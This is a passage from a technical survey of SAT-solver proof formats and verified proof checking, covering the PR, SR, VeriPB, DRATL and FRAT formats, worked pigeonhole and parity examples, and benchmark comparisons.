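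**Splitting the problem.** Heule and colleagues first simplified the formula. When a number occurred in only one remaining triple, they dropped that triple's two clauses, because the number can always take whichever colour is needed. They also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs most often, since swapping red and blue in a solution gives another solution. A program then divided the formula into a million subproblems, each with its own cube, a list of 12 to 49 literals that the solver assumes to be true. Splitting and solving took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 cores.

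**Combining the proofs.** A lemma that the solver derives under assumptions may not follow from the formula alone. Suppose the cube consists of x and y. Adding ¬x and ¬y to every lemma makes the proof valid without the assumptions, and its last lemma, formerly the empty clause, becomes (¬x ∨ ¬y). This clause rules out the cube. The whole proof is then a concatenation of three parts:

1. The transformation proof justifies the simplified formula.
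2. A million cube proofs derive one clause each, which rules out that cube.
3. The tautology proof derives the empty clause from these million clauses, which shows that the cubes cover every case.

The cube proofs took up almost 200 terabytes in DRAT and 14 terabytes after heavy compression, which was still too much to share, so Heule and colleagues published the cubes instead. Because the cubes form a tree, one literal per cube is enough to describe them, and the compressed files came to 68 GB. To check the result, a reader can run the solver on these cubes to regenerate the DRAT proofs, which takes about 13,000 hours of processor time, and then check the proofs in another 16,000. Regenerating the proofs nearly doubles the work of checking, but Heule and colleagues thought it was probably less trouble than downloading and unpacking many terabytes.

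**Checking it with a verified program.** The original check relied on DRAT-trim. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues regenerated the cube proofs, converted them to GRIT and ran their verified checker on all of them:

| Stage | Processor time | Size of the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerating the cube proofs | 508 days | 175 TB |
| Converting them to GRIT | 871 days | 389 TB |
| Verified check of the cube proofs | 2,608 days | |
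| Verified check that the cubes cover every case | 12 minutes | |

The hints more than doubled the size of the proof. The verified check took five times as long as regenerating the proofs, because this early checker used slow data structures taken directly from the proof assistant Coq. But the checker never needed more than 67 MB of memory, while DRAT-trim used up to 1.59 GB. It reads the hints as it goes and can discard deleted clauses, so its memory use depends on how many clauses are active at once and very little on the length of the proof. Since the million subproblems are independent, the work, which takes seven years of processor time, can also run in parallel.

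The transformation proof uses RAT steps, which GRIT could not express. LRAT added support for them in 2017. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues ran two verified checkers on the transformation proof, which adds 68,667 clauses. The Coq checker took about eight and a half minutes, including the time to compare the resulting formula with the one the solver had used. The checker in the proof assistant ACL2 took less than nine seconds. Verified programs had now checked every SAT-related step of the proof. The translation of the original question into clauses was still unverified, but the program that performs it has only 19 lines of C, which a mathematician can read in a few minutes.

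## Shorter proofs for symmetry and counting arguments, 2017–2026

In the Pythagorean triples proof, Heule and colleagues fixed the colour of one number without loss of generality, because red and blue are interchangeable. A single RAT step can't express this, because RAT is justified by flipping the value of one variable, and swapping the colours flips them all.

Counting and parity arguments cause similar trouble. A one-sentence counting argument refutes the pigeonhole formulas, but their short DRAT proofs depend on new variables. Heule, Kiesl and Biere point out in *Strong Extension-Free Proof Systems* (2019) that there are exponentially many variables and clauses a proof could add, so solvers have had little success in finding useful ones. Bounded variable addition works well, but it looks for one specific pattern. The existing way to express symmetry breaking in DRAT also copies the whole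 formula several times.

### Propagation redundancy

*Short Proofs Without New Variables* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere, 2017) proposed the propagation redundancy (PR) rule. It lets a lemma come with a witness, an assignment that shows how to repair any solution the lemma rules out.

Let C be a clause, F a formula and α the assignment that makes every literal of C false and sets nothing else. For any assignment τ, let F[τ] be the formula obtained from F by removing every clause that contains a literal true under τ and deleting the false literals from the other clauses. C is a PR clause with respect to F if some assignment ω makes C true and every clause of F[ω] is a RUP clause with respect to F[α].

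**Adding a PR clause keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable.** Suppose some assignment satisfies F but not C. It agrees with α, so it satisfies F[α]. Every clause of F[ω] follows from F[α], so the assignment also satisfies F[ω]. Changing its values to match ω doesn't affect F[ω], which contains none of the variables that ω sets, and every other clause of F contains a literal that ω makes true. The new assignment therefore satisfies both F and C.

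RAT is the special case in which ω differs from α only in the value of the pivot. A PR witness may change any number of variables, including some that don't occur in the lemma.

### Four pigeons and three holes

Take the pigeonhole formula for four pigeons and three holes. Variables 1 to 3 put pigeon 1 in holes 1 to 3, variables 4 to 6 do the same for pigeon 2, and so on up to 12. The PR proof that Heule and colleagues give for this formula begins with this line:

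```
-3 -10 -3 -10 1 12 0
```

The first two numbers, `-3 -10`, are the lemma, and the second `-3` marks the start of the witness. The lemma rules out placing pigeon 1 in hole 3 and pigeon 4 in hole 1 together. The witness swaps the two pigeons, putting pigeon 1 in hole 1 and pigeon 4 in hole 3.

To check the lemma, compare the formula before and after the trade. Pigeons 1 and 4 have a hole either way, and pigeons 2 and 3 must stay out of holes 1 and 3 either way. Every clause that remains under the witness also remains under α, so the lemma passes. (In a formula this small, unit propagation alone would also accept it. With five or more pigeons, the witness is necessary.)

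The second lemma, `-3 -11`, works the same way for hole 2. Its witness puts pigeon 1 in hole 2 and pigeon 4 in hole 3. The third lemma, `-3`, is an ordinary RUP clause. If pigeon 1 were in hole 3, the first two lemmas would keep pigeon 4 out of holes 1 and 2, and pigeon 1 would keep it out of hole 3, so pigeon 4 would have no hole left.

Three similar lines for each of pigeons 2 and 3 keep them out of hole 3 as well. That leaves three pigeons for two holes, and three more RUP lemmas finish the proof. The whole proof has 12 lines, while the formula has 22 clauses. For larger formulas, the proof removes one pigeon and one hole at a time.

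Heule and colleagues compared such proofs with existing DRAT proofs based on symmetry breaking. They also tried formulas that allow two pigeons per hole:

| Formula | Clauses in formula | PR lemmas | PR check | DRAT lemmas | DRAT check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 pigeons, 10 holes | 561 | 385 | 0.17 s | 3,685 | 0.22 s |
| 51 pigeons, 50 holes | 63,801 | 42,925 | 72 s | 1,708,925 | 3,158 s |
| 25 pigeons, 12 double holes | 27,625 | 2,300 | 1.8 s | 28,183,301 | 1,397 s |
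| 41 pigeons, 20 double holes | 213,241 | 10,660 | 62 s | too large | |

These DRAT proofs weren't necessarily the shortest possible. A later procedure translates any PR proof into DRAT in polynomial time with only one new variable, so in theory DRAT proofs need be at most polynomially longer than PR proofs. In practice, PR has the advantage that a solver can search for short clauses over the variables it already has.

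Finding PR clauses is still difficult. Checking a PR clause takes polynomial time when a witness is given, but deciding whether a clause has a witness is NP-complete. Heule and colleagues describe a solver that looks for PR clauses during its search and finds short pigeonhole proofs. It can find only some of the possible PR clauses, and they were still looking for heuristics that work on general formulas. Codel, Avigad and Heule report in *Verified Substitution Redundancy Checking* (2024) that the solvers that came second and eighth in the 2023 SAT Competition used PR reasoning in preprocessing.

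DPR is the proof format with PR lemmas and deletions, and LPR (linear PR) is its hinted form. They extend DRAT and LRAT, so older proofs remain valid. The program dpr-trim adds the hints. *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*, by Tan, Heule and Myreen, describes the verified checker that reads the result.

### Substitution redundancy

A PR witness can set variables to true or false, but it can't exchange the values of two variables. The pigeonhole proof therefore needs a separate lemma for each hole that pigeon 4 might be in. *Even shorter proofs without new variables* (2023) points out that a PR proof needs linearly many steps to swap two pigeons.

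Substitution redundancy (SR) removes this restriction. Its witness is a substitution σ, which maps each variable to true, false or any literal. Buss and Thapen studied the rule in *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables* (2019). Gocht and Nordström later gave a more general version, which Codel and colleagues use. A clause C is SR with respect to F if every clause obtained by applying σ to F and to C is RUP with respect to F together with the negated literals of C.

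With this rule, Codel and colleagues refute the same formula in five lines (shown here without hints):

```
-10 -10 7 -10 8 11 11 8 9 12 12 9 0
-7 -7 4 -7 5 8 8 5 6 9 9 6 0
-4 -4 1 -4 2 5 5 2 3 6 6 3 0
-11 0
0
```

The first lemma, `-10`, keeps pigeon 4 out of hole 1. The witness, which starts at the second `-10`, takes pigeon 4 out of hole 1 and puts pigeon 3 there. After the third `-10`, the numbers form pairs that map 8 to 11, 11 to 8, 9 to 12, and 12 to 9, so the two pigeons also swap any places they have in holes 2 and 3.

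The checker needs to test only the clauses that the witness changes. For example, pigeon 4's clause `10 11 12` becomes `8 9`, because the witness makes 10 false and swaps 11 and 12 with 8 and 9. To test `8 9`, the checker assumes that pigeon 4 is in hole 1 and pigeon 3 is in neither hole 2 nor hole 3. Pigeon 3 must then also be in hole 1, which is a conflict.

The next two lemmas rule out placing pigeons 3 and 2 in hole 1. The remaining problem, with three pigeons and two holes, takes only two RUP steps. For n pigeons, the number of lemmas grows in proportion to n², compared with n³ for the PR proof and n⁴ for extended resolution. The size of the formula grows in proportion to n³.

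A witness can also map a variable to its own negation, which is useful for parity arguments. A Tseitin formula is built from a graph whose vertices are each labeled odd or even. It is satisfiable exactly when some set of edges meets each odd vertex an odd number of times and each even vertex an even number of times. No such set exists if the number of odd vertices is odd, because every edge has two ends. For some of these graphs, even the shortest resolution proofs are exponentially long.

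An SR proof needs a number of steps proportional to the number of edges. For any cycle in the graph, adding its missing edges to the set and removing those already present changes two edges at each vertex of the cycle, so all the parities stay the same. The proof can therefore assume that one particular edge of the cycle isn't in the set, with a witness that negates the variables of the other edges. This breaks the cycle, and repeating the step eventually leads to a contradiction.

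The largest saving is on a Ramsey problem. If every two of 18 points are joined by a red or blue line, then some four of the points are joined to each other by lines of only one colour. A resolution proof of this takes around a billion steps, but Codel and colleagues wrote an SR proof with 38 steps. Their proof begins by numbering the points so that those joined to point 1 by blue lines come first, which is possible because the names of the points don't matter.

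Codel and colleagues also converted SR proofs from five problem families to LRAT. By geometric mean, the SR proofs had 0.4 percent as many lines as the LRAT proofs and took up 8.5 percent as much space. Part of this difference is due to the conversion, which introduces several new variables for each step. A DRAT proof designed for the problem might be much shorter than a converted one. The SR proofs were handmade, and in 2024 no solver could produce them.

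SR steps are harder to trim than RUP steps. *Even shorter proofs without new variables* explains that whether a clause is SR depends on the whole formula, so the clause has no definite list of antecedents for a checker to trace back. PR and RAT steps have the same problem. The first version of dsr-trim, which adds hints to SR proofs, could only check forwards and therefore tested every lemma.

### VeriPB and cutting planes

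SR still uses clauses, which are clumsy for counting. The checker VeriPB uses inequalities instead. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) defines VeriPB's format, in which true counts as 1, false counts as 0, and ~x means 1 − x. The clause `1 -2 3` becomes x1 + ~x2 + x3 ≥ 1, so at least one of the three literals must be true. Replacing the 1 on the right with k requires at least k true literals, the same condition that a neuron in a binarized neural network tests.

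VeriPB takes its basic steps from the cutting planes proof system. A proof may add two inequalities, multiply one by a positive whole number, or divide one by a positive whole number and round up all the coefficients and the right-hand side. Rounding up the right-hand side is valid because the left-hand side is always a whole number.

These rules refute the formula for three pigeons and two holes in three lines. Variables x1 and x2 are for pigeon 1, x3 and x4 for pigeon 2, and x5 and x6 for pigeon 3:

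| Numbers | Inequalities | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1; x3 + x4 ≥ 1; x5 + x6 ≥ 1 | every pigeon has a hole |
| 4, 5, 6 | ~x1 + ~x3 ≥ 1; ~x1 + ~x5 ≥ 1; ~x3 + ~x5 ≥ 1 | no two pigeons share hole 1 |
| 7, 8, 9 | ~x2 + ~x4 ≥ 1; ~x2 + ~x6 ≥ 1; ~x4 + ~x6 ≥ 1 | no two pigeons share hole 2 |

```
pol 4 5 + 6 + 2 d;
pol 7 8 + 9 + 2 d;
pol 1 2 + 3 + 10 + 11 +;
```

Each `pol` line puts the operation after the numbers it applies to, as some pocket calculators do. The first line adds inequalities 4, 5 and 6, which gives 2~x1 + 2~x3 + 2~x5 ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives ~x1 + ~x3 + ~x5 ≥ 1.5, and rounding up gives

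~x1 + ~x3 + ~x5 ≥ 2

This is inequality 10, and it means that at least two of the three pigeons are not in hole 1, so the hole has at most one. The second line derives the same for hole 2 as inequality 11. The last line adds these two inequalities to the three that require each pigeon to be in a hole. Each of the six variables now appears once as x and once as ~x, which always sum to 1, so the left side is 6. The right side is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, which gives the contradiction 6 ≥ 7.

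VeriPB can also express the steps of clausal proofs. A RUP lemma becomes a `rup` line, and a RAT lemma becomes a `red` line whose witness sets the pivot to true. The `red` rule accepts any substitution as its witness, so it also covers SR. VeriPB is stricter than DRAT-trim about unit clauses. It carries out their deletions, and it doesn't add unit clauses that the solver did not log.

**Breaking many symmetries** needs a further rule. For each symmetry, a symmetry-breaking tool typically requires that the solution, read as a binary number, be no larger than its image under that symmetry. The first constraint is easy to justify, because a solution that violates it can be replaced by its image. But a `red` step has to preserve all earlier constraints, and applying a second symmetry to a solution may violate the constraint that broke the first.

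VeriPB's dominance rule avoids this by separating the core constraints, which include the original formula, from those derived later. If a solution violates the new constraint, the witness must turn it into one that satisfies the core constraints and is strictly smaller in a fixed order. The smaller solution may violate derived constraints, including the new one, in which case the same argument produces a still smaller solution. There are only finitely many assignments, so this process must end with a solution that satisfies all the constraints. The checker only has to confirm that each step would make the solution smaller, without carrying out the process.

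A single inequality can compare two solutions as binary numbers, but its coefficients double with each variable, so comparing 100 variables takes coefficients of up to 2⁹⁹. In the 2026 format, a proof can also define the order with auxiliary variables that compare one position at a time, which keeps the coefficients small.

For a verified result, VeriPB translates the proof into a smaller set of rules, with hints in the order of propagation, and the verified program CakePB checks the translation. Anders and colleagues see no reason to use VeriPB when a solver's reasoning fits DRAT efficiently, but recommend it for counting, symmetry breaking and Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of parity constraints. VeriPB therefore suits solvers that break symmetries, such as satsuma-iter+kissat, which won the 2026 main track. FRAT-XOR, an extension of FRAT, has its own steps for parity.

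### Lemmas with parameters: DRATL

Another way to shorten proofs is to avoid repeating the same reasoning. When a pattern occurs in a hundred places with different variables, a clausal proof has to derive its consequences a hundred times. DRATL, which Bryant and colleagues introduced in 2026, adds lemmas with parameters to DRAT. Each lemma consists of assumed clauses, conclusions and a proof of the conclusions from the assumptions. The proof file can then apply the lemma to different variables, with one line for each application.

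Their example uses the first seven clauses of the eight-clause formula from earlier sections. These clauses are satisfiable, and every solution makes x1 false and x2 and x4 true. A lemma can record these three conclusions, and three lines apply it to three copies of the clauses with different variables.

An elaborator expands DRATL into ordinary DRAT, so existing checkers can read the result. The expanded proof contains the proof of each lemma only once, however often the lemma is applied. The elaborator does this by adding new variables that record which conclusions hold. If any conclusion were false, there would be a first application with a false conclusion. Further clauses make the lemma's parameters equal to the variables of that application. The lemma's proof then derives the same conclusion, which is a contradiction, so all the conclusions hold.

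**The mutilated chessboard** is an n × n board without two opposite corners. For even n, dominoes can't cover it, because both missing squares have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. Resolution proofs of this grow exponentially with n, and for n = 20 the solver Kissat writes more than 65 million clauses. Bryant and colleagues wrote proofs that scan the board column by column and count modulo 3. Even without lemmas, these DRAT proofs are smaller than the published PR proofs, so well-chosen new variables can shorten a proof more than a stronger proof rule does.

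Without lemmas, the proofs stay under a million clauses up to n = 140. With lemmas for rectangular blocks of the board, they stay under that limit up to n = 384, and from about n = 380 they are smaller than the formula itself. Bryant and colleagues could validate the proofs with lemmas only up to n = 420, because DRAT-trim needs more than 30,000 seconds for larger boards.

**Queen graphs** pose a colouring problem. The task is to colour an n × n board with n colours so that no two squares a queen's move apart have the same colour, which is impossible for n = 8, 9 and 10. Every row, every column and both long diagonals would have to contain every colour. This is a pigeonhole argument, so solvers can't easily find it. A single lemma proves it for all of these lines, and the solver CaDiCaL then receives the conclusions as hints:

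| Board | Solving without hints | Solving with hints | Steps to derive hints, no lemmas | Steps to derive hints, with lemma | Checking the whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 5.7 s | 0.01 s | 134,352 | 5,126 | 0.1 s |
| 9 × 9 | 801 s | 0.26 s | 247,320 | 7,198 | 0.6 s |
| 10 × 10 | over 3,600 s | 12.5 s | 427,240 | 9,773 | 11 s |

All the solving times include symmetry breaking, which fixes the colours on one diagonal. Certifying it takes n² SR steps, which for the 10 × 10 board is only 100 of the 403,613 steps in the complete proof. However, Bryant and colleagues knew which symmetry to use, while a general tool has to find the symmetries first.

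**Mycielski graphs** contain no triangles but need more and more colours as they grow. The textbook proof uses induction, reducing each graph to the previous one in several ways. In DRATL, this becomes a sequence of lemmas, each proved by applying the previous one. For the largest graph tested, the expanded proof has 248,343 steps and takes 32 seconds to check, compared with 1,653,905 steps when every application gets its own copy.

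In all three studies, people who already understood the problem wrote the lemmas. Bryant and colleagues suggest that solvers could detect repeated patterns and create lemmas themselves. They also want the elaborator to write LRAT directly, since it already has most of the hints. Verified checkers could then read its output without the DRAT-trim step, which limited the chessboard proofs.

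## FRAT: optional hints from the solver, 2021–2024

A DRAT proof leaves out how the solver derived each lemma, so DRAT-trim has to search for a derivation when it converts the proof to LRAT. LRAT, by contrast, requires complete hints for every lemma. CaDiCaL adds clauses at more than 30 places in its code, many of them in inprocessing, and each would need its own code to produce hints. Some hints also take extra computation, for instance when the solver shortens a learned clause. This work is wasted if the formula turns out to be satisfiable.

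Baek, Carneiro and Heule first presented the FRAT format in 2021 and describe it in *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2022). FRAT is a compromise that makes hints optional. The solver writes the hints it can easily supply, and an untrusted program called an elaborator finds the rest and outputs LRAT. Solver authors can start without hints and add them where they save the most time.

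### The lines of a FRAT file

Each kind of line starts with its own letter:

| Example | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `o 3 2 3 -4 0` | the original formula contains the clause `2 3 -4`, which gets the number 3 |
| `a 9 2 4 0` | add the clause `2 4` as number 9 |
| `l 7 6 1 0` | hints for the addition just before |
| `d 9 2 4 0` | delete clause 9, which is `2 4` |
| `r 9 40 0` | clause 9 now has the number 40 |
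| `f 10 2 0` | clause 10, which is `2`, still exists at the end |

Lines that start with `c` are comments.

**Original clauses** can appear in any order and under any numbers, and the solver can omit those it doesn't need. **Additions** follow the rules of LRAT, including the negative hints for RAT steps, and can also carry a PR witness. Unlike an LRAT checker, the elaborator sorts hints that are in the wrong order, and it ignores incorrect hints and searches for a derivation itself.

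A solver author may not want this leniency while debugging. *The FRAT format and FRAT-rs*, Carneiro's manual for the elaborator, describes a strict mode that rejects wrong hints and an extra-strict mode that also rejects missing ones. Another option checks lemmas that the final contradiction doesn't depend on. The elaborator normally skips these, so it can produce a valid proof without detecting that the solver logged a bad clause.

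**Relocations** are for solvers that don't number their clauses. Baek and colleagues modified MiniSat to use each clause's memory address as its identifier, which takes no extra memory. When MiniSat reorganizes its memory, clauses move to new addresses, and the solver logs the changes in an `r` line. The modified CaDiCaL instead stores a number with each clause, using eight bytes per clause.

**Final clauses** come at the end of the file, where the solver must list every clause it has not deleted, including the empty clause.

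### Reading the file backward

DRAT-trim needs a forward pass before its backward pass because a DRAT file does not list the clauses that remain at the end of the proof. It also keeps the whole proof in memory.

A FRAT file contains this list, so the elaborator can start at the end and undo the proof line by line. It removes a clause when it reaches the clause's addition and puts it back when it reaches the deletion. `d` lines have literals as well as a number because the elaborator reaches the deletion before the addition and may not have read the clause yet. The number identifies which addition the clause belongs to, even if the formula has several identical copies. At each point in the proof, the elaborator holds only the clauses that the solver had there.

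The binary version of the format also has to work in reverse. It encodes literals in the same way as binary DRAT, so the addition of clause 9 and its hints become

`61 09 04 08 00 6c 0e 0c 02 00`

Here `61` is the letter `a` and `6c` is the letter `l`. FRAT marks hints with their own letter, so every zero byte ends a segment and the next byte is always a letter. In binary LRAT, an addition has one zero byte between its literals and its hints and another at the end. When a program reading backward finds `61` after a zero byte, that byte could be either the letter `a` or the hint −48, which has the same encoding.

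### From FRAT to LRAT in two passes

The four-lemma RUP proof of the eight-clause example shows how elaboration works. Suppose the solver gives no hints for the lemma `2` and also logs a lemma it doesn't need, `1 3`. After eight `o` lines for the original clauses, the file continues:

```
a 9 2 4 0 l 7 6 1 0
a 10 2 0
d 9 2 4 0
a 11 1 3 0 l 6 8 3 0
a 12 4 0 l 10 4 6 2 0
a 13 0 l 10 12 8 2 5 0
```

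Twelve `f` lines follow, for clauses 1 to 8 and 10 to 13.

**The first pass** goes backward, marks the clauses that the proof needs and fills in missing hints. The elaborator loads the clauses from the `f` lines and marks only the empty clause. It then processes the other lines from last to first:

| Line | Action | Newly marked clauses |
|---|---|---|
| `a 13` | check the hints | 10, 12, 8, 2, 5 |
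| `a 12` | check the hints | 4, 6 |
| `a 11` | skip the lemma, which has no mark | |
| `d 9` | put clause 9 back without a mark | |
| `a 10` | search for hints and find 9, 3, 1, 5 | 9, 3, 1 |
| `a 9` | check the hints | 7 |

The search for clause 10 is ordinary unit propagation, as in any RUP check.

The elaborator writes the lines it keeps to a temporary file in reverse order. Whenever it marks a clause, it also writes a deletion, which ends up right after the clause's last use, as in DRAT-trim's output.

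**The second pass** reads the temporary file from the end, which restores the original order. It matches the `o` lines with the clauses in the actual formula and renumbers the lemmas without gaps, so clause 12 becomes 11 and clause 13 becomes 12:

```
9 2 4 0 7 6 1 0
9 d 7 0
10 2 0 9 3 1 5 0
10 d 1 3 9 0
11 4 0 10 4 6 2 0
11 d 6 4 0
12 0 10 11 8 2 5 0
```

The result is an ordinary LRAT file, and a verified checker can read it without any knowledge of FRAT. (If the proof contains PR steps, the output is LPR.)

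### How much the hints save

Baek and colleagues first had CaDiCaL write FRAT without hints. To decide where to add them, they made each place in the code that adds clauses log its own label, then counted the labels on benchmark problems. A few places accounted for most of the lemmas. Adding hints at the three or four most frequent places reduced elaboration time by more than 70 percent. In the published version, about a third of the places produce hints.

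The main experiment used the problems that CaDiCaL had refuted in the 2019 SAT Race. There were 97, but DRAT-trim ran out of memory on one of them, with 32 GB available. FRAT-rs, the elaborator, handled that one too. On the other 96, the two methods compare as follows:

| | DRAT and DRAT-trim | FRAT and FRAT-rs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent solving | 42% | 85% |
| Share of time spent on conversion to LRAT | 58% | 15% |
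| Average peak memory for conversion | 2,659 MB | 319 MB |
| Highest peak memory for conversion | 21.5 GB | 2.99 GB |

Writing FRAT slowed CaDiCaL by 6 percent. Converting FRAT to LRAT took 84 percent less time at the median than converting DRAT to LRAT, and solving and conversion together took 46 percent less. The LRAT files were about the same size with either format and took about as long to check. The temporary file written during conversion was on average less than a third the size of the FRAT file.

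Baek and colleagues don't report what share of lemmas had hints overall, but it clearly varied a lot. On problems where CaDiCaL mostly used the techniques they had covered, conversion took almost no time. Where it relied on less common inprocessing, many lemmas had no hints and FRAT-rs was about as slow as DRAT-trim.

They also removed all the hints and reran the conversion to separate the effect of the hints from that of the backward-readable format. They first had to add some of DRAT-trim's optimisations to FRAT-rs, because the original version was about half as fast as DRAT-trim on proofs without hints. The improved version was only slightly slower than DRAT-trim and used about as little memory as before. The hints therefore save time, but the memory savings come from the format, so a solver that produces no hints can still benefit if its proofs are too big for DRAT-trim.

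### Where FRAT did worse

The developers of CaDiCaL tested FRAT independently and found a much smaller speed advantage over DRAT than the original experiment had. In *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) used 127 unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT Competition and measured the whole process, including the final verified check, which the original experiment did not count. Compared with solving alone, certification took 125 percent more time on average with FRAT and 180 percent more with DRAT.

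FRAT's overhead also varied much more from problem to problem. One family of problems submitted by Amazon Web Services took less than ten minutes to solve, but FRAT-rs never finished within the time limit, while DRAT-trim finished in about 100 minutes. On a computer twice as fast, FRAT-rs took nearly ten hours to convert one 400 MB proof from this family. Pollitt and colleagues could not explain this. They had also found a bug that made FRAT-rs much slower outside its extra-strict mode, so the slowness may be due more to the tool than to the format.

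The modified CaDiCaL had problems too. It produced faulty proofs for some formulas that contained one-literal clauses, and its hints often listed the same clause several times. It didn't support shrinking, a newer method of shortening learned clauses, so Pollitt and colleagues had to switch shrinking off for the comparison.

FRAT files are also large. In *Efficient Proof Checking with LRAT in CADICAL* (2023), Pollitt and colleagues give detailed figures for one Sudoku problem with a huge proof:

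| | DRAT and DRAT-trim | FRAT and FRAT-rs |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | 4,801 s | 5,349 s |
| Size of the solver's proof | 21 GB | 78 GB |
| Conversion to LRAT | 5,639 s | 1,907 s |
| Size of the LRAT proof | 13 GB | 23 GB |
| Verified check | 812 s | 900 s |
| Total | 11,252 s | 8,156 s |

The FRAT proof was nearly four times the size of the DRAT proof, but the whole process took about a quarter less time. Lammich's gratgen was faster still, bringing the total for the DRAT proof down to 6,043 seconds with 64 threads, but it needed more than 128 GB of memory and had to run on a machine with 2 TB.

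### Parity constraints

Baek and colleagues designed FRAT so that others could add new kinds of lines, and suggested parity reasoning as a candidate. A parity constraint, or XOR, requires an odd number of its literals to be true. Solvers such as CryptoMiniSat can add two of these constraints, like equations, to get a third, and solve large systems of them by Gaussian elimination. This reasoning is awkward to express in clauses, because a constraint on k variables takes 2^(k−1) clauses unless the encoding uses extra variables.

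The advantage over plain CDCL can be large. Soos and Bryant (2023), in *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination*, mention a formula of 102 parity constraints, with 153 variables and 408 clauses, that Kissat failed to refute in 16 hours. They connected CryptoMiniSat to TBUDDY, a library that justifies each parity step with ordinary clauses over many new variables. On formulas of the same size and type, the solver then took 0.03 seconds on average, and FRAT-rs checked the proofs in 0.06 seconds.

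Soos and Bryant chose FRAT because DRAT-trim handled so many new variables poorly. TBUDDY supplied hints for all its lemmas and CryptoMiniSat for more than half of its own. On harder problems, which mix parity with counting, CryptoMiniSat solved every problem in under 20 seconds when it did not produce proofs, but exceeded the one-hour limit on 10 of the 40 largest when it did. Proofs could reach 100 GB, and FRAT-rs sometimes took three times as long to check a proof as the solver had taken to produce it.

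### FRAT-XOR and XLRUP

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends FRAT to FRAT-XOR, which lets CryptoMiniSat log parity steps without translating them into clauses. An elaborator turns the file into XLRUP, which adds parity steps to LRUP (LRAT with only RUP steps). The verified checker cake_xlrup then reads the result.

Their example has three clauses, `1 2`, `-1 -2` and `-3`, and one parity constraint, `x 1 2 -3`. The letter `x` means that an odd number of the literals x1, x2 and "not x3" must be true. This is the XLRUP proof:

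```
o x 1 1 2 -3 0
i x 2 1 2 0 1 2 0
x 3 3 0 1 2 0
i 4 3 0 3 0
5 0 3 4 0
```

Parity constraints have their own numbering, separate from that of the clauses. The proof works as follows:

1. The first line gives the original parity constraint the number 1.
2. Clauses 1 and 2 together mean that exactly one of x1 and x2 is true. The second line records this as parity constraint 2.
3. The third line adds the two parity constraints. x1 and x2 cancel out, and what remains is that x3 must be true.
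4. The fourth line turns this into an ordinary clause, number 4.
5. Clause 4 contradicts clause 3, so the last line derives the empty clause by unit propagation.

The FRAT-XOR file is almost identical, except that the solver can leave out the hints for the last line. The elaborator copies parity steps into the output without checking them. cake_xlrup then checks them, packing each constraint into bytes so that it can add two constraints with fast machine instructions.

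**Certified counting.** Tan and colleagues needed these proofs for ApproxMC, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. ApproxMC adds random parity constraints, each satisfied by about half the solutions. Once m constraints have reduced the number of solutions below a threshold, it lists the remaining solutions and multiplies their number by 2^m. With the standard settings, the threshold is 73. ApproxMC repeats the process nine times and takes the median, which is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80 percent probability.

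Tan and colleagues proved this guarantee once, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Each run then needs evidence that the program followed the algorithm. For each of the nine rounds, the certificate lists at least 73 solutions with m − 1 constraints and fewer than 73 with m constraints. The checker must also confirm that the second list is complete, so that excluding the listed solutions makes the formula with m constraints unsatisfiable. This takes only one unsatisfiability proof per round, however many times ApproxMC called the solver to find m.

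ApproxMC produced certificates for 1,202 of 1,896 benchmark problems, only nine fewer than it could solve without them. Tan and colleagues tried four ways of checking the unsatisfiability proofs, with the same limits of 5,000 seconds and 16 GB that the counter had:

| Solver and proof format | Problems certified |
|---|---|
| CaDiCaL with LRAT | 527 |
| MiniSat with parity reasoning and VeriPB | 563 |
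| CryptoMiniSat with TBUDDY and FRAT | 623 |
| CryptoMiniSat with FRAT-XOR | 1,018 |

FRAT-XOR proofs were on average 30 times smaller than the TBUDDY proofs. On average, certification took 4.6 times as long as counting. Most of the failures were due to lack of memory.

A certified count can still be wrong, because the guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the random bits are truly random. But the work exposed errors in software that people were already using. While adding proof logging to CryptoMiniSat, the team found a bug in its handling of parity constraints that the solver's regular fuzzing could not have found. They also fixed a slight bias in ApproxMC's random sampling and an infinite loop that certain random seeds could trigger.

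### Current use

Biere, Faller and colleagues (2024) list FRAT among the formats that CaDiCaL can write, along with DRAT, LRAT and VeriPB. CryptoMiniSat uses FRAT-XOR, and FRAT-XOR's developers have since added steps for the neurons of binarized networks. The SAT Competition doesn't offer FRAT as an option.

FRAT is less needed for ordinary clausal proofs now that CaDiCaL can write complete LRAT by itself. Before that, an early proof-producing version of the parallel solver Mallob needed complete LRAT from its copies of CaDiCaL, so its developers had to switch off every technique for which the FRAT version didn't provide hints, including most inprocessing. FRAT remains useful for solvers that can't yet justify all their steps, and as a base for formats with new kinds of reasoning.

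## cake_lpr and other formally verified checkers, 2017–2026

DRAT-trim and FRAT-rs both write LRAT proofs, which a formally verified checker then reads. "Verified" means that someone has used a proof assistant to prove that whenever the checker accepts a formula file and a proof file, the formula it parsed has no solution.

The theorem guarantees only that if the checker accepts a proof, the formula is unsatisfiable. A verified checker may still reject a valid proof, and even a program that rejected everything would satisfy the theorem. Developers rely on tests to show that their checkers accept valid proofs. The theorem holds for any proof file, even if the solver is broken or someone has tampered with the file.

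A verified checker's result can be trusted only if the proof assistant's kernel, which checks each inference, is sound. The parser must also read the formula correctly, the compiler must translate the checker correctly, and the operating system and hardware must run it correctly. The verified checkers differ mainly in how many of these assumptions their developers replaced with proofs.

### The checkers of 2017

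Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote two verified checkers for LRAT, one in Coq and one in ACL2. The Coq theorem has a very simple form:

for all c and O: if refute(c, O) = true, then c is unsatisfiable

Here c is the formula and O is the LRAT proof after some preprocessing. Because the statement covers all O, the origin of the proof is irrelevant.

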